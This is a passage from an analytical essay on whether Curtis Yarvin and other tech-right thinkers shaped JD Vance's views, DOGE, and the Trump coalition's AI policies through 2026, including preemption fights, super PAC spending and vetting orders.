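Vance connected Yarvin with the idea of purging the government. Yarvin's slogan for this is RAGE, or "Retire All Government Employees", and Jamison and Dwoskin say that Vance and Masters both referred to it during their campaigns. In a recording that WBUR played, Yarvin wants a president to work around the existing executive branch by "creating a new one which has all the power", and to retire the people in the old one. Vance would instead keep the existing branch and staff it with his own side. He did not propose shareholders, sovereign cities or an end to elections, and he was a candidate for office at the time. The Independent's *Commentator who reportedly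 influenced JD Vance's politics calls Trump admin a 'failure'* reports that he called Yarvin's view "too pessimistic" during the same podcast.

Vance could have found most of this without Yarvin. Trump's strategist Steve Bannon had promised the "deconstruction of the administrative state" in 2017, and in October 2020 Trump signed an order, Schedule F, to make officials in policy jobs much easier to dismiss. Ian Ward, a Politico reporter who covers the right, said on WBUR's programme that he thinks Vance names such thinkers partly to signal that he belongs to the New Right, a circle of perhaps 100 or 200 people, and that they deal more in abstract theory than in policy. This is a good reason not to attribute neocameralism to Vance, but a weaker one in the case of RAGE, which is a simple policy.

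Vance's vocabulary adds a little evidence of Yarvin's influence. In other remarks from 2021 he spoke of "redpilling", said that America was in a "late Republican period" like Rome's, and accused universities of controlling "what we call truth and what we call falsity". Yarvin says all of these things, and the last is close to his account of the Cathedral. But American conservatives were attacking universities long before Yarvin was born (William F. Buckley published *God and Man at Yale* in 1951), and comparisons with Rome are older than the United States.

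Vance's and Yarvin's accounts of how well they know each other don't quite match. Vance has said he considers Yarvin a friend, and *Free Radicals*, on the Mises Institute's site, says Thiel, Vance and Masters all do. Yarvin told the Post that he met Vance at social gatherings when Vance worked for Thiel. In July 2024, the month Trump chose Vance as his running mate, Yarvin wrote that he had "barely even met" Vance, whom he called a "random normie politician". He had an obvious reason to play down the acquaintance then, because it was embarrassing Vance. The following January he told Politico that "in almost every way, JD is perfect". They had spoken briefly at a party over the inauguration weekend. The Nerd Reich's *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'* takes its title from Vance's greeting, which Yarvin seems to have enjoyed. They evidently like each other, but nobody has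 shown that Vance asks Yarvin for advice.

### RAGE and DOGE

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, was the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led from January 2025 and that formally ended in July 2026. It resembled Yarvin's plan in that a chief executive from Silicon Valley fired officials on the president's authority, but the two differed a good deal. Yarvin wanted to retire everyone, and The Bulwark's *Curtis Yarvin's Cranky Yearnings* quotes him proposing to do it on full pay, which would give officials less reason to resist. He told Politico that the right course for almost any agency was to build a new one, although he would keep the Coast Guard. He also wanted the president to order the Federal Reserve to fund the new institutions. DOGE fired thousands of people but left most agencies in place with fewer staff, and by May 2025 its savings were far short of the $2 trillion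 Musk had promised.

DOGE looks more like what Musk had already done at Twitter. He dismissed most of the company's employees after buying it in 2022, and the government's mass resignation offer of January 2025 reused the subject line of his email to Twitter's staff, "Fork in the Road".

DOGE's resemblance to Yarvin's ideas would be weak evidence of his influence on its own, but two people who advised DOGE told Jamison and Dwoskin that it was no accident. One said Yarvin had given "the most crisp articulation" of DOGE's purpose, and talked of reducing "the power of the cathedral". One of the two called it "an open secret" that everyone making policy had read him. Nobody had decided over dinner at Mar-a-Lago to carry out Yarvin's ideas, one said; it was "more like, Yarvin is the brain". This is real evidence of influence, but the advisers are unnamed, and people can read a writer without following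 his plan. Musk did not respond to the Post, and Yarvin said he and Musk had never met.

Tait's view fits these facts best. He thinks DOGE would probably have existed without Yarvin, but that Yarvin spent years "creating a justifying framework for it". If he is right, Yarvin's writing explains how some of the staff understood their work, and perhaps how far they were willing to go, but not why Musk had the job.

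Yarvin himself wants no credit for the second Trump administration. He compared DOGE to an orchestra of chimpanzees attempting Wagner. He thought that driving scientists out gained nothing, and would have won them over with more money and simpler grant applications. The Nerd Reich's *Panicked Curtis Yarvin—JD Vance guru—Plans to Flee USA* reports that by October 2025 he was writing that the second Trump revolution was failing "because it deserves to fail". In a post of 27 December he called the administration "a tragedy" because he thought it had been too timid. He argued that it had stopped concentrating power after its first few months and was now "too well-integrated with the permanent government".

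Danielle Allen, a Harvard political philosopher who debated Yarvin, has "no question" that his work was a blueprint for DOGE, and isn't sure he is "a reliable witness to his own views". She is right that a theorist has good reason to disown a failure. But "blueprint" is too strong a word, because Yarvin's plan was to bypass the old agencies, which is different from what DOGE did. WBUR broadcast that plan almost six months before DOGE began, so he didn't invent the difference afterwards.

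### The quarrel over his importance

Gil Duran, the journalist who writes The Nerd Reich, argues that Yarvin matters a great deal. His New Republic article *Where J.D. Vance Gets His Weird, Terrifying Techno-Authoritarian Ideas* calls Vance "a Thiel creation" and says both men got their ideas "at least in part" from Yarvin. His best evidence is the podcast, and he treats the Post's report on DOGE as confirmation. He also shows how much Vance owes Thiel, who employed him, invested in his fund and spent $15 million on his Senate campaign. That money is evidence of Yarvin's influence only if Thiel was passing on Yarvin's ideas, which is the weakest part of Duran's argument.

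Duran sometimes claims more than his evidence supports. On WBUR's programme he noted that Srinivasan and Vance had both compared purging the government to "de-Baathification", the removal of Saddam Hussein's party from Iraqi public life. But Vance served in Iraq as a Marine and would have known the word without learning it from a blogger. *Antichrist, Hitler and JD Vance's 2028 problem* (Duran, 2026) calls Thiel and Yarvin "both mentors to Vance". That is fair to say of Thiel, but a few parties and a mention on a podcast are not enough to call Yarvin a mentor.

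Beauchamp (2026), in *The unbearable emptiness of Curtis Yarvin*, accepts that Yarvin has influenced Vance, Thiel and Musk but denies that Yarvin has anything to say. He examines a post in which Yarvin explains the Republicans' midterm losses by claiming that American "parties are armies" and that a Democratic victory in 2028 would very likely produce a permanent one-party state. Yarvin gives no evidence that radicals have taken over the Democrats, and Beauchamp notes that House Democrats had just backed the moderate Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker by 251 votes to 11. Beauchamp is persuasive about the recent posts, but "There is nothing there" is unfair to the early ones, where Yarvin at least worked out a design and worried about how it could fail. As evidence of Yarvin's influence on Musk, Beauchamp links to a New York Times article about Yarvin and Musk's idea of a third party, published in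 July 2025, after Musk had left DOGE.

Some of the influence may have run towards Yarvin. In her New Yorker profile, *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (2025), Ava Kofman says that his influence on the right "maybe can't be overstated", but also that he gets many of his ideas from conversations with powerful people. Scott Alexander's complaint that Yarvin dropped his old safeguards once Trump was in power also suggests this, because Yarvin would not have needed to abandon so much of his programme to keep up with his readers if they had been following it.

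The Bulwark takes a middle position, that Yarvin gave the tech right permission more than new ideas. This fits Vance fairly well. By the time he named Yarvin on the podcast, Trump had already tried to make officials easier to fire. Vance added a willingness to fire all of them and defy the courts.

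## Do these ideas shape the coalition's positions on AI?

When Vance credited Yarvin in 2021, he was talking about the civil service. One can test whether the four currents also shaped the coalition's positions on AI by comparing the policies each implies with what the coalition did, and then asking whether something simpler explains any match.

### The programme of 2025

Vance stated the position at a Paris summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He promised to put American workers at the centre of AI policy. He also said people should be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, because the rules may mainly protect that company from competitors.

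The White House turned this into a programme in July 2025 with *America's AI Action Plan*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026, co-wrote it. The plan calls for agencies to remove rules that slow AI down, speed up permits for data centres and encourage open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. But it also calls for government experts to test leading models for national-security risks, and for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips.

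Congress has twice failed to pass preemption, which would override state AI laws with federal ones. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Populists such as Steve Bannon campaigned against the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, after a second attempt failed, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from the states.

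Sacks also attacked "doomers", his term for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. In August 2025 he said they were wrong because the leading models were staying close in ability and none was improving itself and rapidly pulling ahead. In October he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His August argument has held up poorly. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement in September 2026 that AI now leads more than a quarter of the company's research and development.

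### What the donors bought

Investors then paid for a campaign to elect a friendlier Congress. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) reported the launch of Leading the Future, a $100 million network of super PACs, political funds that can spend without limit as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its organisers want a single set of federal rules that overrides stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a spending tracker page, reports that the network's committees raised $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. NOTUS also names Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir with Thiel, among the 2025 donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network claimed to have raised more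 than $140 million, but that figure includes affiliated groups, one of which is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

The money achieved little. The network spent more than $8.1 million in a Democratic primary in New York against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. The network's largest spending on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", and that the network finished with just over $20 million left.

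Donors and strategists had already begun to retreat. A week before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman had told his staff he no longer planned a second $25 million gift. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency funds together and finds that most of their money in competitive races backed losing candidates.

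The network's spending looks like ordinary lobbying. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats, and all $8.2 million of its attack spending was against Bores. Yarvin told his followers to avoid even campaign contributions, and Srinivasan would have told them to leave. Andreessen is a better case for influence, because he named e/acc and Land as sources in his manifesto two years before he paid for the campaign. No other link between the four currents and the coalition's AI policy is better documented. But an investor who had never heard of e/acc or Land, and just wanted cheaper and more uniform rules, could have spent the money the same way.

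### The government takes more control

In the spring of 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. They drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg phoned Trump and urged him to drop it. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Trump postponed the signing, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

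Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies both develop advanced models, so the two men had a commercial reason to object. But Anthropic and OpenAI, which would have had to submit their models, had indicated support for the order. Another part of Trump's base wanted him to go further. That same week, Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists signed a letter asking the government to test and approve powerful models before companies release them.

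On 2 June Trump signed a weaker order, which cut the review period from 90 days to 30. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, highlights section 3(c), under which nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), Sacks used that phrase because companies could now comply without delaying their models. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that accelerationists were still in charge. It notes that most large developers had already agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release.

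That conclusion soon looked premature. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned only on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. Sacks had been right that licensing could arrive without a law, but officials used an existing power that did not depend on Trump's order. Anyone who opposed licensing on principle had much more reason to fight the export controls than a voluntary review, even though the company they hurt was a rival.

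Trump was also talking about the government owning part of the AI industry. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that by June the government held shares in chipmakers, miners and quantum computing firms, and attributes his interest to an eye for profit. Officials discussed having AI companies voluntarily give the government shares, perhaps to pay dividends to every household. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025.

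Sacks also objected to this, warning about "corporate-government fusion" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would give the government half of each large AI company, but his reasons apply to smaller stakes too. He feared that a government with its own AI could rewrite history, watch everyone and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He was mainly worried about a future government using these powers against conservatives.

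### What each current would recommend

The main texts of the four currents contain almost nothing about most of these policies, so the table lists inferences from their principles. "Silent" means no recommendation follows from those principles.

| Policy | Neoreaction | Network state | E/acc | What the coalition did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Divided: a patchwork lets each territory choose, but an all-powerful president would overrule them | Keep them, so that people can move to the rules they prefer | Divided: fewer rules allow faster growth, but varied rules allow more experiments | Tried to override them, in Congress and by executive order |
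| Licensing of AI models | Silent: the ruler decides | Let each community decide | Oppose | Ruled it out in the June 2026 order, then came close to it ten days later |
| Open-weight models | Silent | Silent | Support | Encouraged them in the Action Plan |
| Government vetting before release | Silent, though Yarvin sees no danger to look for | Silent | Oppose | Kept it voluntary and cut the period from 90 days to 30 |
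| Government stakes in AI companies | Silent: Yarvin's state is a business, but it lives off land | Silent | Oppose | Trump favoured them and Sacks objected |

Neoreaction predicts almost none of the coalition's positions on AI. The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models looks a little like rule by a chief executive, but the department used export controls, which presidents of both parties have used against technology companies. The network state idea wrongly predicts the coalition's position on state laws and predicts little about its other positions. Land's accelerationism implies that Trump should remove every restraint, including those that protect people, which nobody in the coalition has proposed.

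E/acc fits the coalition's positions on AI much better. It is consistent with the support for open-weight models, the clause against licensing and the resistance to vetting, but not with the Commerce Department's intervention or Trump's interest in shares. The matches are good evidence of influence only if the rival explanations can't account for the same positions.

### Simpler explanations

The investors' commercial interest explains their support for preemption better than e/acc does. A start-up that sells in every state would rather comply with one set of rules than with fifty, whereas e/acc's enthusiasm for variety is a reason to let states set different rules. Commercial interest also explains the support for open-weight models, since Andreessen Horowitz funds young companies that build on them and has invested in Mistral, a French company that releases them. It explains less about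 vetting, because AI companies took opposite sides in May. It explains least about government stakes, which Altman proposed even though handing over shares would cost a company's owners money.

Competition with China explains some policies that e/acc can't, such as export controls on chips and security tests. It also explains the support for open-weight models at least as well as e/acc does. The Action Plan calls for making American open models the world's standard and cites the strategic value of doing so, while the e/acc texts give no reason to care which country wins. But fear of China can justify opposite decisions. Trump cited it when he postponed the vetting order, and an official could also cite it to justify keeping a dangerous hacking tool under government control.

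Anger at Joe Biden's policies accounts for much of the hostility to licensing. In October 2023 Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. At the start of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he still blamed the "prior administration" for constraining AI developers. Andreessen has said Biden's officials told him in 2024 that they would allow only a few large AI companies and that start-ups shouldn't bother. If true, this helps explain why he endorsed Trump that summer. But it can't explain his manifesto, which he published two weeks before Biden signed the order.

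Silicon Valley's older libertarianism also explains the opposition to licensing and vetting. The activist John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace independent of governments in 1996. In 1997, 25 years before e/acc began, Bill Clinton's administration adopted the principle that private companies should lead on internet commerce.

Sacks's behaviour in September 2026 fits this older tradition better than e/acc, because he was objecting to compulsion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. Altman and Musk agreed, though Musk had lobbied against voluntary vetting four months earlier. Trump called the warnings a "SICK conspiracy". Sacks, however, told Amodei and Altman to "Go ahead and pace the frontier" and to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, in a post that Hashim and colleagues quote. He may have been calling their bluff, since he also suspected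 an "election-season psyop". But someone who thought, as Andreessen does, that slowing AI causes deaths could not have recommended a voluntary slowdown.

Libertarianism can't explain why the same people work so closely with the government. In a 2024 essay for Project Syndicate, the historian Quinn Slobodian argues that they oppose the state only until it becomes a customer. Thiel wanted to escape politics in 2009, but Palantir now gets nearly half its revenue from public money. Andreessen Horowitz lobbies for companies that seek defence contracts. In early 2017 Srinivasan deleted his Twitter history while Trump was considering him to run the Food and Drug Administration. Slobodian finds a reason for the change in Thiel's 2020 preface to *The Sovereign Individual*, a book Srinivasan admires about escaping the state. Thiel wrote that the book did not predict the rise of China or advances in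 AI. Slobodian concludes that technological supremacy now seems to require a powerful state that will hand over its citizens' data.

Slobodian is persuasive about the contracts but less so about hypocrisy. Someone who thinks drug regulators cause deaths might well want to run the agency to weaken it, and Srinivasan later went back to building communities abroad. The point about contracts helps explain the events of 2026, because a company that depends on government contracts has good reason to keep quiet when officials use their power against a competitor.

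### Thiel and the Antichrist

Thiel opposes controls on AI for his own religious reasons. He explained them in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and reporters at the Washington Post and the Guardian obtained recordings. Part of his argument comes from René Girard, a French thinker he knew at Stanford. Girard held that people copy one another's desires and so become rivals, and that ancient societies stopped the resulting violence by uniting against a scapegoat. In his view, Christianity exposed the scapegoat as innocent, which left people without their old way of making peace just as they were acquiring weapons that could destroy the world.

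The other part comes from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party. Schmitt feared a single world state, and wrote about the *katechon*, a force in one of St Paul's letters that holds back the Antichrist. Thiel combines the two. He thinks people who are terrified of nuclear war, climate change or AI will obey anyone who promises peace and safety, and will end up under a world government that halts technology. He said the Antichrist of this century would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", and mentioned the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples.

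None of this depends on the ideas of Yarvin, Srinivasan or e/acc. Thiel had already drawn on Girard and Schmitt in an essay for a 2004 conference, three years before Yarvin's first post. He also expects less of AI than Verdon does. In June 2025 he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that AI would fall short of a total transformation of society.

Thiel's argument is weakest where it moves from regulation to tyranny. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons by treaty since 1968 without creating a world state. Douthat also objected that a world government would need the kind of surveillance and military technology that Thiel invests in. Thiel replied that he didn't think he was building tools for the Antichrist.

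### Vance between two tribes

Vance has to keep the investors and the social conservatives in one coalition, and many social conservatives think they are losing. In *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, Ehrett (2026) recalls that Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, proposed an alliance between technology and the family in February 2025. A year later, he writes, the technology industry's priorities were "firmly in the driver's seat". He cites wider access to abortion pills, online gambling and a new eugenics, and says the two sides were bound to separate because they disagree about what a human being is. The vetting order of May 2026 supports his complaint, because three billionaires could reach Trump by phone while Bannon's group wrote an open letter. But the withdrawal of Anthropic's models ten days after the final order shows that the billionaires do not always win.

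At an Andreessen Horowitz event in March 2025, Vance called himself "a proud member of both tribes", meaning the techno-optimists and the populists. Two months later he told Douthat that the Catholic Church, which he joined in 2019, was better equipped than the US government to give moral leadership on AI, a role he said the government was not equipped for. He also worried that China would continue developing AI if America paused.

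He took the same two-sided position in September 2026, when he rejected Amodei's call for regulation on the All-In podcast. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said (Times of Oman, *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation*, 2026). If it was too late for that, he said, the companies should build defences and share them. He complained that firms desperate for protection against Anthropic's hacking tools couldn't get access to those tools. But according to press reports cited by Kahn, his own White House had in the spring stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos.

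In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) calls the remarks a "half-skeptical act" aimed at the next presidential election. Vance has an electoral motive, since 60 per cent of voters in one poll that Hashim and colleagues cite wanted to slow AI down for safety even if China got ahead. But part of his position is older than the campaign. In mid-September he also called the companies' requests for regulation "a bit of a trojan horse" (quoted in Rupar, 2026), and he had said much the same in Paris nineteen months earlier.

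E/acc explains very little of this, since no accelerationist would tell a company to stop. Thiel, Vance's old patron, is a likelier influence. Vance mocked the idea of a "one-world governance structure" for AI, which sounds like Thiel's lectures. But American conservatives have feared world government since the founding of the United Nations, so Vance's view may not have come from Thiel. The two men also disagree about the Church, which Vance looks to for guidance on AI. Thiel told his audience in San Francisco that he worried Vance was too close to the pope.
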